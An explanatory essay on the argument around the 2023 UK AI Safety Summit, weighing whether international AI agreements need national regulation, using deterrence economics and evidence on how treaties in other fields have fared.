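# International agreements and national regulation of AI: the argument around the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

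## The events of 2023 and the terms of the debate

In 2023 the United Kingdom tried to bring governments together over the risks of artificial intelligence. It convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI in July and hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Over the same months, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government chose not to introduce an AI law at home. Critics' central claim, made in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), was that international agreements on AI are unlikely to work without strong national rules. Sunak answered that governments had to understand the technology before they could write sensible laws for it.

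The summit dealt mainly with frontier AI, its name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. GPT-4, one of the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, was the best-known example in 2023. British officials also used the older, broader term "foundation model". The UK government's June 2023 press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* defines a foundation model as a general-purpose system, trained on massive data sets, that people can apply to tasks across the economy.

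A developer is a company that trains AI models, as OpenAI trained GPT-4, rather than one that only uses them, such as a law firm that drafts contracts with ChatGPT. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak named three "frontier labs": Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and the other two are American firms that had opened London offices that spring.

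### The white paper of March 2023

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March. A white paper sets out government policy, often before a bill goes to Parliament. In 2018 ministers had agreed with a House of Lords committee that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate and that existing regulators could best judge what their own sectors needed, as Roberts, Babuta and colleagues recount in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023). A national AI strategy reopened the question in 2021, and the white paper largely confirmed the earlier answer.

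At its core are five principles for anyone who develops or uses AI:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust
- their workings should be open and explainable, to a degree that suits the use
- they should treat people fairly
- there should be proper oversight of each system, and somebody should answer for it
- people should be able to challenge a harmful outcome or decision and seek a remedy

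The government planned to issue these principles to existing regulators rather than create a new one for AI. Each regulator would work out what the principles meant in its own field. The Information Commissioner's Office, for instance, would apply them to personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority to financial firms. A central government team would watch for risks that cut across sectors and for gaps between regulators' remits. The plan focused on uses of AI because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Donelan's foreword contrasts a chatbot that summarises a long article with one that gives medical advice.

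The principles had no legal force of their own. The government said that it would not put them in statute "initially", because it feared that rigid requirements would hold back innovation. It expected to place a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles later, when Parliament had time, but would drop that plan if the voluntary version worked. Roberts and colleagues point out that regulators gained no new enforcement powers as a result.

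AI was still subject to British law. Data protection law, equality law and the rules on medical devices all applied to it. A regulator could pursue a company whose system broke these laws, but not one that merely ignored the five principles. The larger gap was in the oversight of developers. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, many regulators could in practice examine a technology only after someone sold it or put it to use, and they lacked powers to make developers meet safety requirements beforehand.

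The European Union, by contrast, was negotiating a draft AI Act that would sort AI systems by risk, ban some uses and place legal duties on the companies behind others. Roberts and colleagues thought Britain was unlikely to pass a comparable law.

### From the white paper to the summit

In April 2023 the government put an initial £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, a team of specialists within government set up to research the safety of the newest models and build British expertise in them. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June and reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. It had no regulatory powers, so its access to models depended on the developers' consent. On 12 June Sunak announced that the three frontier labs had promised it "early or priority access" to their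 models.

The summit plan had become public a few days earlier, on 7 June, when Sunak was in Washington to meet President Biden. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* described a meeting of countries, technology companies and researchers that would agree safety measures for the most significant risks. It also announced that the Foreign Secretary would raise AI at the UN Security Council.

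That debate took place on 18 July, with Britain in the Council's rotating presidency and the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, in the chair. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), three invited speakers addressed the Council before the member states did: the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. On the same day, in London, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a briefing to accompany its longer July report on the white paper. The Institute welcomed the summit and the money for the Taskforce, and made 18 recommendations for stronger UK rules, including parliamentary time for a law on foundation models and a duty on those models' developers to report to government.

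Pressure for a statute also came from Parliament. On 31 August, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The committee scrutinises the department that wrote the white paper, and six of its eleven members, including the chair, Greg Clark, belonged to the governing party. They called the white paper a welcome first effort that already risked falling behind the technology. They asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. A general election was coming, and the members thought a new law was unlikely before late 2025 if ministers missed that session of Parliament.

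Sunak replied to such calls on 26 October, a week before the summit. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models and study their risks. The institute later absorbed the Taskforce's work. He also proposed an international panel of experts to report on the state of AI science, and confirmed that he had invited China to Bletchley Park.

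Other governments acted before the summit. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set out how American agencies should deal with AI and ordered new reporting requirements for developers. The same day, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies that includes Britain, Japan and the United States, issued a statement on AI (2023) and a code of conduct for developers. The summit, held on 1 and 2 November, brought together governments, AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Its main product was the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by governments, and developers also made some commitments.

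### Agreements, rules and promises

These events produced several kinds of commitment with very different legal weight, though commentators often call all of them "AI governance". More specific terms make the argument easier to follow.

An international agreement is any joint undertaking by states. It is binding if the states accept a legal obligation to one another, as they do in a treaty. In the Security Council debate, Guterres proposed that states conclude a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control.

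A non-binding agreement records what states intend or recommend, and a state that departs from it breaks no law. For example, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, report publicly on what the models can do, and protect them from theft. The G7 governments described the code as "voluntary guidance" for developers to follow while governments worked out more lasting rules, and said that different jurisdictions might carry it out in different ways. The code did not require any G7 country to legislate, and it set no penalty for developers that ignored it.

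National regulation means rules that a state can enforce by law against companies and others within its jurisdiction. The term covers British data protection law but not the white paper's five principles, which are voluntary guidance. EU legislation also counts, although 27 countries share it, because public authorities can enforce it against companies.

Biden's order is the clearest example from that autumn of a national rule for frontier developers. In section 4.2, the President instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a powerful model that could also be used to cause serious harm (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to cover the company's training plans, its protection of the model against theft and the results of its safety tests. Until the Secretary set a different threshold, the duty covered any model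 whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, rather than a new statute from Congress. A government can therefore sometimes regulate AI with powers it already holds, but rules made this way are easy to undo. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as Werner notes in an update to *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Executive Order* (2023).

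A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal duty to keep, such as the three labs' promise to give the British Taskforce early access to their models. That promise and the American reporting duty were both meant to give a government information about models that outsiders could not otherwise inspect. The American government could demand the information, whereas a lab that broke its promise to the British would have faced embarrassment and perhaps the threat of a future law.

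### The question in dispute

Nobody in this argument opposed international agreement. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Commons committee both supported the summit, and the committee wanted as many countries as possible to be invited. The two sides disagreed about what an agreement requires of national law, and people on both sides tended to treat two questions as one.

One question is whether international agreements on AI can work without national rules. The Institute thought this unlikely, and it set a demanding standard for success, which was that an agreement should make AI safer and prevent harm. A declaration with many signatures could still fail to meet that standard. The other question is whether the agreement or the national rules should come first.

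Whether international agreements depend on national law is a separate question from which should come first. A minister could accept that every agreement needs national law to support it and still prefer to negotiate first, so that each parliament then legislates to a common standard. Someone else could think a non-binding declaration is useful on its own but want a national AI law immediately, for domestic reasons such as unfair hiring software. In many fields, treaties come before the national laws that carry them out, so a country's lack of rules when it signs does not show that it will never need any.

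The statements of 2023 look less opposed when these questions are separated. The Institute wrote that national frameworks must "underpin" agreements, meaning that agreements depend on them, though it also wanted legislation on foundation models as soon as possible. Sunak's refusal to rush concerned timing. He did not say that agreements could do without national law permanently, and his own government expected, in its white paper, to place a statutory duty on regulators. The committee argued for a bill on different grounds, fearing that if Britain waited, EU or American rules would become the world's default.

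The Institute also claimed that the credibility of Britain's bid for leadership on AI depended on "getting the domestic regime right". This claim is about one country's influence, which is a separate question from whether international agreements need national rules to work. Britain's credibility might depend on its domestic regime even if agreements work well without national rules. If agreements do need them, a host with no AI law of its own might still persuade other governments to pass theirs.

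## The argument that international agreements need national law

The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in its July 2023 briefing that international agreements are unlikely to make AI safer or prevent harm "unless they are underpinned by robust domestic regulatory frameworks". It said these frameworks needed to "shape corporate incentives and developer behaviour in particular".

The word "unlikely" leaves room for exceptions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's longer report repeats the sentence but also contains a stricter version, that agreements "will only be effective if" such frameworks support them. A single agreement that worked without national rules would disprove the strict version but not the cautious one. The cautious version, which appears in both documents, is the fairer one to test.

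The Institute did not set out its reasoning in steps. The numbering below is a reconstruction from its publications of that summer:

1. Whether AI causes harm depends largely on what developers do when they build and release models.
2. International agreements bind states, and they reach companies only through national law.
3. Companies in competition with one another change course only when their incentives change.
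4. Voluntary commitments do not change those incentives enough.

If all four statements are true, an agreement without national law leaves developers with much the same reasons to act as before.

### Where the harm arises

Davies and Birtwistle (2023) argue in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, an article for the Institute, that many AI harms are best dealt with while a model is in development. One reason is that many products are built on the same model, such as GPT-4. If the model will readily explain how to make a bomb, every product built on it may have the same fault, and a small company that only rents access to the model cannot retrain it.

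Another reason is that a trained model is a digital file, which people can copy, steal or pass on, and running it takes far less computing power than training it did. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes it important to have rules in place before and during training, when few organisations can afford the hardware.

However, developers do not fully control how others use their models. An employer might use hiring software in a way that discriminates against some applicants, even if the developer built the underlying model carefully. Davies and Birtwistle themselves wrote that risk depends closely on where people use a system and does not simply grow with its technical power. Such harms strengthen the case for national law, because the law must also cover employers, banks and hospitals, but they weaken the Institute's emphasis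 on developers "in particular".

### How an agreement reaches a company

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI that requires each party to address the risks from private companies' use of AI and to declare how it will do so. A company's actual duties therefore depend on the law where it operates. The EU, which ratified the treaty in May 2026, declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies through its AI Act. Ukraine, which has signed but not ratified, chose to take "other appropriate measures". The declarations appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

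Trager and colleagues proposed to use this route deliberately. Under their plan, an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Each country's own regulator would deal with the developers on its territory, so governments would not have to reveal their laboratories' secrets to foreign inspectors. Countries in the scheme would pass laws against importing products that contained AI from uncertified countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) described a similar arrangement, in which a country without a certified regime for frontier AI could not import advanced chips. In both designs, countries that joined the international agreement would mainly be promising to have good national law.

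Developers also took part in the Bletchley Park summit and made promises there directly, and the G7's code of conduct is addressed to developers rather than to states. International meetings can therefore influence companies without national legislation, but they cannot place companies under a legal duty. The second step of the argument is sound only if "reach" means "oblige" rather than "influence".

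Davies and Birtwistle suggested that governments might use contracts to make developers' promises mandatory before legislation was ready. A court could enforce such a contract without any AI statute, but the developer would first have to agree to it.

Some agreements do not require any company to change. Two nuclear powers could agree that a human will always decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and each government could keep that promise by giving orders to its own forces. Similarly, the expert panel that Sunak proposed before the summit needed scientists and money but no regulator. The Institute's claim is about companies, so these cases limit its scope but do not refute it.

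Whether an agreement needs national law is sometimes unclear. The ban on autonomous weapons that Guterres proposed to the Security Council would apply first to armies. But a state that also wanted to stop its arms manufacturers from selling such weapons abroad would need an export law and officials to enforce it.

### Competition between developers

Suppose two developers are about to release rival models, and a thorough safety test would delay each release by two months. If only one runs the test, the other reaches customers first. Both might prefer that both test, but each has a reason to skip the test because neither can rely on the other to run it. A law requiring both to test would remove much of that worry.

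Trager and colleagues feared that unrestrained competition would push companies to spend as little as possible on safety. They also feared that governments might loosen their rules to give their own companies an advantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, argues that even well-intentioned developers face competitive pressure to neglect dangers that fall mainly on other people.

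Companies sometimes change even when their incentives do not. In the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described taking part in a rapid review of the six biggest AI companies. The team compared the companies' safety policies with a 42-point list of good practice that the UK government had published just before the summit. Meta and Amazon received lower grades than the others. None of the six had a legal duty to follow the list, so something else must explain why some did better, possibly their managers' convictions. Whatever the reason, it was not enough to make any company meet every standard.

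Self-interest can also make AI developers cautious. Trager and colleagues point out that one serious AI failure could frighten investors and turn the public against the whole industry, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. But every developer would share that loss, whereas a company that skips a test keeps all the money it saves.

### How large a penalty has to be

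Economists have a simple model of when the threat of punishment works. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the field, start from someone who weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. If *G* is the gain, *p* the chance that the authorities catch and punish the offender, and *F* the fine, the offence does not pay when

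*p* × *F* > *G*, or equivalently *F* > *G* / *p*.

A developer might gain €50 million by skipping a safety test, through lower costs and an earlier release. If the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out, only a fine above €500 million would deter the company. Even a €200 million fine would have an expected cost of only €20 million, so the company would still gain €30 million on average.

Real penalties can fall short of this level. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a page on the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A €500 million fine is therefore possible only for a company with a turnover of about €16.7 billion or more. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum is €150 million, so the offence would be unprofitable only if the chance of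 being caught were more than one in three.

The model assumes that a company cares only about its average result and knows the true odds of being caught, and neither assumption is quite realistic. Executives who dread a ruinous fine might obey even when breaking the rules would be more profitable on average, while those who underestimate the chance of being caught might break rules that it would be more profitable to follow. Polinsky and Shavell note that people respond to the odds they perceive, so hiring more inspectors may achieve little until companies notice them.

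### What each part of national regulation adds

A law can change every term in the sum. The table starts with the same developer and changes one thing at a time. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows the model.

| Change | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|
| No change: a gain of €50 million and a 10% chance of detection | more than €500 million |
| Reporting duties and inspections raise the chance of detection to 50% | more than €100 million |
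| The regulator can also bar the model from sale, which would cost the company €300 million | more than €200 million |
| A public testing service makes the test quicker and cheaper, so that skipping it gains only €20 million | more than €200 million |
| The regulator makes mistakes: it clears 20% of the guilty companies it investigates and fines 10% of the innocent ones | more than about €714 million |

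The table omits the law's most basic contribution, a requirement to run the test, because the calculation depends on it. Without that requirement, skipping the test is not an offence, and the regulator has nothing to detect or punish.

A duty to test also allows the state to act before anyone is hurt. Suppose that skipping the test creates a 1% chance of an accident that does €20 billion of damage, an expected harm of €200 million. If the company only has to pay after an accident and is worth €3 billion, it can lose no more than €3 billion, so its expected loss is €30 million. That is less than the €50 million it gains by skipping the test, so the company skips it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines this weakness in accident law, where people and firms may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause. The penalty needed to deter the company from skipping the test is much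 smaller than the cost of the disaster, and Polinsky and Shavell give this as a reason to penalise dangerous acts rather than wait for their results.

A regulator is more likely to detect problems if developers have to give it information. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted developers to notify the government when they began large training runs and to share the results of their internal audits. Without such a duty, a regulator might not learn that a model existed until it was on sale.

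The law can also encourage companies to report their own offences. A developer facing a 10% chance of a €500 million fine has an expected loss of €50 million. If it can instead report itself and pay €49 million, it reduces its expected loss by €1 million. Polinsky and Shavell show that this hardly weakens deterrence, since the offence still costs almost as much as before. Self-reporting also saves the regulator an investigation and may alert it in time to limit the damage.

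The last row of the table shows why expertise is important. Clearing guilty companies lowers the expected fine for breaking the rule, and fining innocent ones raises the expected fine for obeying it. Together, these errors reduce the difference between the two expected fines, in this case by 30%. A government with a good statute but few people who understand AI might therefore need larger fines than a competent regulator would to deter companies equally well.

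### Reputation, customers and liability

The fourth step, that voluntary commitments do not change incentives enough, is the hardest to establish by argument alone, because companies that break their promises may lose customers, staff or investors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of controls on AI chips, lists customer pressure, investor pressure and fear for reputation among the possible reasons for developers to regulate themselves.

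The expected cost of breaking a law can include damage to reputation as well as fines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a company that handles personal data. Safeguards cost the company 10 crore Indian rupees a year (a crore is ten million). Without them, there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs and that the authorities detect and punish it. The company would then pay a fine of 250 crore and suffer 100 crore of damage to its reputation. Its expected loss is 15% of 350 crore, or 52.5 crore, about five times the cost of the safeguards.

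These numbers also support an argument against the Institute. The expected damage to reputation alone is 15 crore, which is more than the safeguards cost, so a company in that position would adopt the safeguards even without a fine.

But the result depends heavily on the chance of exposure. Below 10%, the threat to reputation alone no longer outweighs the cost of the safeguards, while adding the fine keeps the threat large enough until the chance falls to about 3%. Exposure is one of the things a voluntary system provides least reliably, because nobody has the power to demand evidence. Fluet and Mungan, two economists who study reputation and punishment, found that in some cases the best policy is a symbolic penalty, with the state paying for detection only so that the public learns who broke the rules. In such cases a country could regulate effectively without heavy fines, but it would still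 need investigators with legal powers.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that social disapproval can partly replace law enforcement, but they expect it to fail where the private gain is large or where other people are unlikely to notice the offence. Both can apply when an AI developer skips a safety test, because an early release may be worth a great deal and customers cannot tell from a chatbot's answers which tests the developer skipped.

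Governments can also put pressure on developers through procurement. A health ministry can refuse to buy any model that has not passed an independent test, even without an AI law. The strength of this threat depends on how much the developer sells to governments, and one that sells mainly to the general public would lose little. If a lost contract would cost €200 million in profit and the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is €20 million, too little to outweigh a €50 million gain.

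Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, influences how companies behave even without a regulator. It still depends on national law, which courts apply when they award compensation. The Institute included liability among its proposals and warned that without it, developers might push legal and financial risk onto the smaller firms that use their models.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared lawsuits with safety rules on four grounds: who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A customer who loses money because of a shop's faulty chatbot knows whom to sue, and the shop can probably pay. It is much less likely that victims of a biological attack could prove that a particular model had helped the attacker, or that any developer could compensate them all. The case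 for regulation is therefore strongest for rare disasters, which were also the summit's main concern.

### Which countries need strong law

An agreement about training frontier models may not need strong regulation in every country that signs it. Just before the summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) observed that only a few countries and laboratories were developing the most powerful systems. Trager and colleagues reproduce a count of significant machine learning systems from 2022, in which the United States had 16, Britain had 8, China had 3, and seven other countries had 9 between them. If the first three countries could control their own developers, a signatory with no developers might have little to enforce.

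Ó hÉigeartaigh allowed for this point by arguing that national bodies would be vital, "especially in the countries housing frontier AI developers". The Institute's sentence would be more accurate with a similar qualification.

The list of countries that matter could grow, however, because strict rules in the main host countries give companies more reason to move to countries with weak ones, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for running finished models, notes that national law binds foreign providers only where they sell or operate, and that a determined company can relocate its computing instead of complying. The import bans that Trager and colleagues proposed would address this problem, because a developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose its customers in the certified ones. Countries with large markets therefore matter even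 if they host no developers. The Institute's proposed reporting duty would likewise have covered companies that sold models to British organisations from abroad.

### Others who argued for national law in 2023

The Institute said, in effect, that an agreement needs national regulation to work, but it did not say that regulation is enough on its own. Even if every signatory had an excellent regulator, the agreement could still fail, for example because governments had promised too little.

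Trager and colleagues, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that national law also needs international agreements. They thought domestic rules could give companies strong incentives to behave well but would be insufficient alone, because stolen models, cyberattacks and engineered diseases can all cross borders. This is compatible with the Institute's view, since agreements may still need national law, and the two differed mainly in emphasis. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones for an international regime, with agreement on its structure within six months. They also wanted countries to get help building up their own regulators.

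Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote after Bletchley that the world could not rely on voluntary self-regulation for so powerful a technology, and that regulators should be able to intervene at each stage of a model's development, as they do with new medicines. But Ó hÉigeartaigh called international governance "equally important" and wanted domestic and international regulators to work together, whereas the Institute treated national law as the foundation.

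A group of civil society participants issued a joint statement on 1 November, the first day of the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) lists seven organisations and five individual experts as signatories, including the Institute itself, the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They argued from experience for "enforceable regulatory mandates" over voluntary measures, and said that companies should not assess themselves. They asked governments to enforce existing laws first, then pass new ones that would require independent tests, make clear who was liable when things went wrong, and give regulators new powers to impose sanctions.

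This supports the fourth step of the Institute's argument, but the signatories did not argue that international agreements depend on national law. They were mainly concerned about harm that was already happening, such as discrimination by software that helps set workers' pay or decides who receives benefits. They would have wanted national rules for that reason even if international agreements worked without them.

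Davies and Birtwistle's appeal to history came closer to direct evidence for the Institute's claim. They wrote that many ambitious international agreements had begun with great fanfare but were then poorly implemented, meaning that states did not do enough to turn their promises into law and changed conduct at home. They gave no examples, and the point can only be settled by looking at how treaties in other fields have fared.

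## What makes an agreement effective, and the record of treaties in other fields

People call an international agreement a success for four reasons: many states signed it, those states comply with it, governments or companies behave differently because of it, or it reduced the harm that prompted it. Judging the last two requires a comparison with what would have happened without the agreement, so a list of signatures or a table of results cannot establish them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's claim was about reducing harm.

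### A treaty that its members kept

In the early 1980s, sulphur dioxide from European power stations and factories was drifting across borders and falling as acid rain. In the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The 21 signatories listed in a minister's answer to the House of Lords (Hansard, 1985), including Sweden, Canada and the Soviet Union, met the target.

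Countries chose whether to join the protocol, and Britain, Poland, Spain and the United States stayed out. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, allowed for this choice when they tried to separate the protocol's effect on emissions from other influences. They found that emissions had fallen significantly in the countries that ratified, but that the protocol itself had "no discernible effect". Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, reports that a likely explanation is that heavy industry was declining and energy policy was changing for unrelated reasons.

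The Helsinki protocol therefore attracted signatures and compliance but did little to change countries' conduct or reduce harm. The air became cleaner mostly for other reasons, though a small effect of the protocol might not have shown up in the statistics. The protocol was also an early step in a series of agreements with more demanding rules.

Non-binding promises on air pollution had mixed results. In 1984, Sweden and like-minded states pledged to cut sulphur by 30%, and Byrne credits them with shaming others into the binding protocol a year later. Twelve states made a similar pledge on nitrogen oxides at Sofia in 1988, but only three achieved the promised 30% cut by 1998.

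An agreement can also change conduct and still fail to prevent harm. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give the example of the International Whaling Convention. Its members kept fully to the catch limits, but the whale population crashed because the limits were too high.

An agreement can be effective even if countries break it. If ten countries each promise to halve their pollution but cut it by only 40%, all ten have broken the agreement, yet they have achieved far more than ten countries that promise a 5% cut and deliver it.

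### Why states break their promises

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, thought that states rarely decide to cheat on treaties and that most violations have other causes. They reasoned that governments put great effort into negotiating treaties and need not sign those that do not suit them. They also thought that once a treaty is in place, officials tend to follow it by routine, as they follow other rules. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody could prove a general tendency to comply, and they adopted it as a working assumption.

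Unclear wording can make an agreement less effective. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade agreement, prohibited quotas on imports. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese companies "voluntarily" limited their own sales. It was debatable whether this broke the agreement.

Some states also break treaties because they lack the means to comply. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a treaty on sulphur requires it to change what power companies and drivers do. Chayes and Chayes thought a state would need a "full-blown domestic regime" to do this. It must pass a law, write detailed regulations, and find officials with the skill and money to apply them. The European Community built part of such a regime with a 1984 directive that led to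 emission limits for new industrial plants and a 1988 directive that set reduction targets for existing ones.

Countries with fewer resources struggle even with simpler duties, such as reporting. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the member states had fully reported their use of these chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Chayes and Chayes added that industries take years to change, so a country that is carrying out a treaty slowly may seem to be breaking it.

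Their account of sulphur treaties matches the second step in the Institute's argument, that agreements reach companies through national law. They thought the best remedies were better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state was doing. They saw little use for sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but doubted that this showed much, because most treaties may require little. They imagined a school board member comparing orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both make equally few mistakes at concerts, and the board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. Governments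 also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect countries to break.

Downs and colleagues called the missing factor "depth", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more profitable. The reasoning comes from the theory of repeated games. Let *C* be what a country gains in each period from a treaty that both sides keep, and *D* what it gains in a period when it cheats while the other side complies, both compared with having no treaty. If the other side responds by suspending the treaty for *n* periods, cheating does not pay as long as

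*D* − *C* ≤ *C* × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ),

where δ is the present value of one unit of benefit received a period later. With δ at 0.95, the figure that Downs and colleagues used, the sum in brackets is about 1.85 for a two-period suspension and 19 for a permanent one. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. A treaty that reduces tariffs by 5% needs the threat of a two-period suspension. Even the threat of a permanent one can support a reduction of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

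The history of arms control gave them some support. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was easy to keep because it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. The naval treaty that the great powers made in Washington after the First World War required more and had many more violations. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20% larger than announced, which is hard to blame on vague wording or a shortage of officials. In the 1990s, governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers and at the same time made retaliation against rule-breakers almost automatic.

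But some deep arms treaties had little enforcement. START, for example, reduced long-range nuclear warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues partly discounted such cases because the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour was no longer a fair comparison. That may be right, but their argument depends heavily on estimates of what states would have done without a treaty. They conceded that their measure of depth was crude.

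The dispute affects what national AI law could achieve. If Chayes and Chayes are right, a country that signs an AI agreement but fails to keep it probably needs a better regulator. If Downs and colleagues are right, a government with an excellent regulator might still tell it to go easy on the country's own developers when strict enforcement would help foreign rivals. Both could be right about different promises. A duty to share test results is like the reporting duty in the Montreal Protocol, which many states needed only help to meet. A limit on how powerful a model anyone may train is more like a limit on the size of warships, because a country could gain an advantage over its rivals by breaking it.

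### What studies of many treaties found

Both sides in that dispute relied on examples they had chosen. A team that included Steven Hoffman and Mathieu Poirier instead combined the statistical evidence on 53 treaties, in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022. In an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier said they had searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only 82 of these gave enough detail to be combined.

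Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the team included only quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. It converted their results to a common statistical scale so that it could compare one treaty's effect on trade with another's effect on torture. It then looked for differences between policy fields and between treaty designs. Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, a news report on the study, gives the number of treaties with enforcement mechanisms.

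| Field | Treaties analysed | Treaties with enforcement mechanisms | Measurable effect in the intended direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No |

"Enforcement" here means sanctions against states, such as financial penalties or expulsion from a treaty body. Outside trade and finance, it was the only design choice the team found to be associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which counts against Chayes and Chayes's heavy reliance on transparency. Poirier and Hoffman concluded that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

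However, the evidence for that advice is thin. Only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, and both concerned the environment. They may have done better because of something else they had in common. Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without such mechanisms.

The results for the other fields also warrant caution. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may have studied some treaties too little to detect a benefit. The analysis associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, but almost every country has joined that convention, leaving few non-members for comparison. According to Down To Earth, one study of the Convention against Torture found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found the opposite effect. The researchers suspected that authoritarian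 governments sign such treaties for immediate political advantage.

Davies and Birtwistle claimed that many ambitious agreements disappoint because states implement them poorly. The 2022 study supports the claim that many disappoint. It did not test whether poor implementation is the cause, because it compared the designs of treaties rather than the strength of each country's laws.

One of its results suggests that law matters less than the Institute thought. Treaties had larger measured effects at signing than after ratification or entry into force, and Poirier inferred that the negotiations, with the attention they attract, might do more than the legal steps that follow. Alternatively, governments may tend to sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case neither the negotiations nor the law caused the change.

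### Courts and campaigners at home

Beth Simmons, an American political scientist, argues that trade treaties can work without formal sanctions because countries can retaliate in kind, while human rights treaties often fail because they lack this threat. A country that shuts out its neighbour's goods can expect the neighbour to do the same, so both have a continuing reason to keep the agreement. Hardly any government would respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens, and few will sacrifice much to punish it in other ways.

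In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) looked for the effects of treaties inside the countries that ratify them. A treaty can put a subject on the government's agenda, give judges a rule to apply and encourage people to organise to demand what their government has promised. Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile ratified the Convention against Torture, and later governments used it to hold him to account. Simmons combined such cases with statistics from many countries and found that ratification led to better practice on average.

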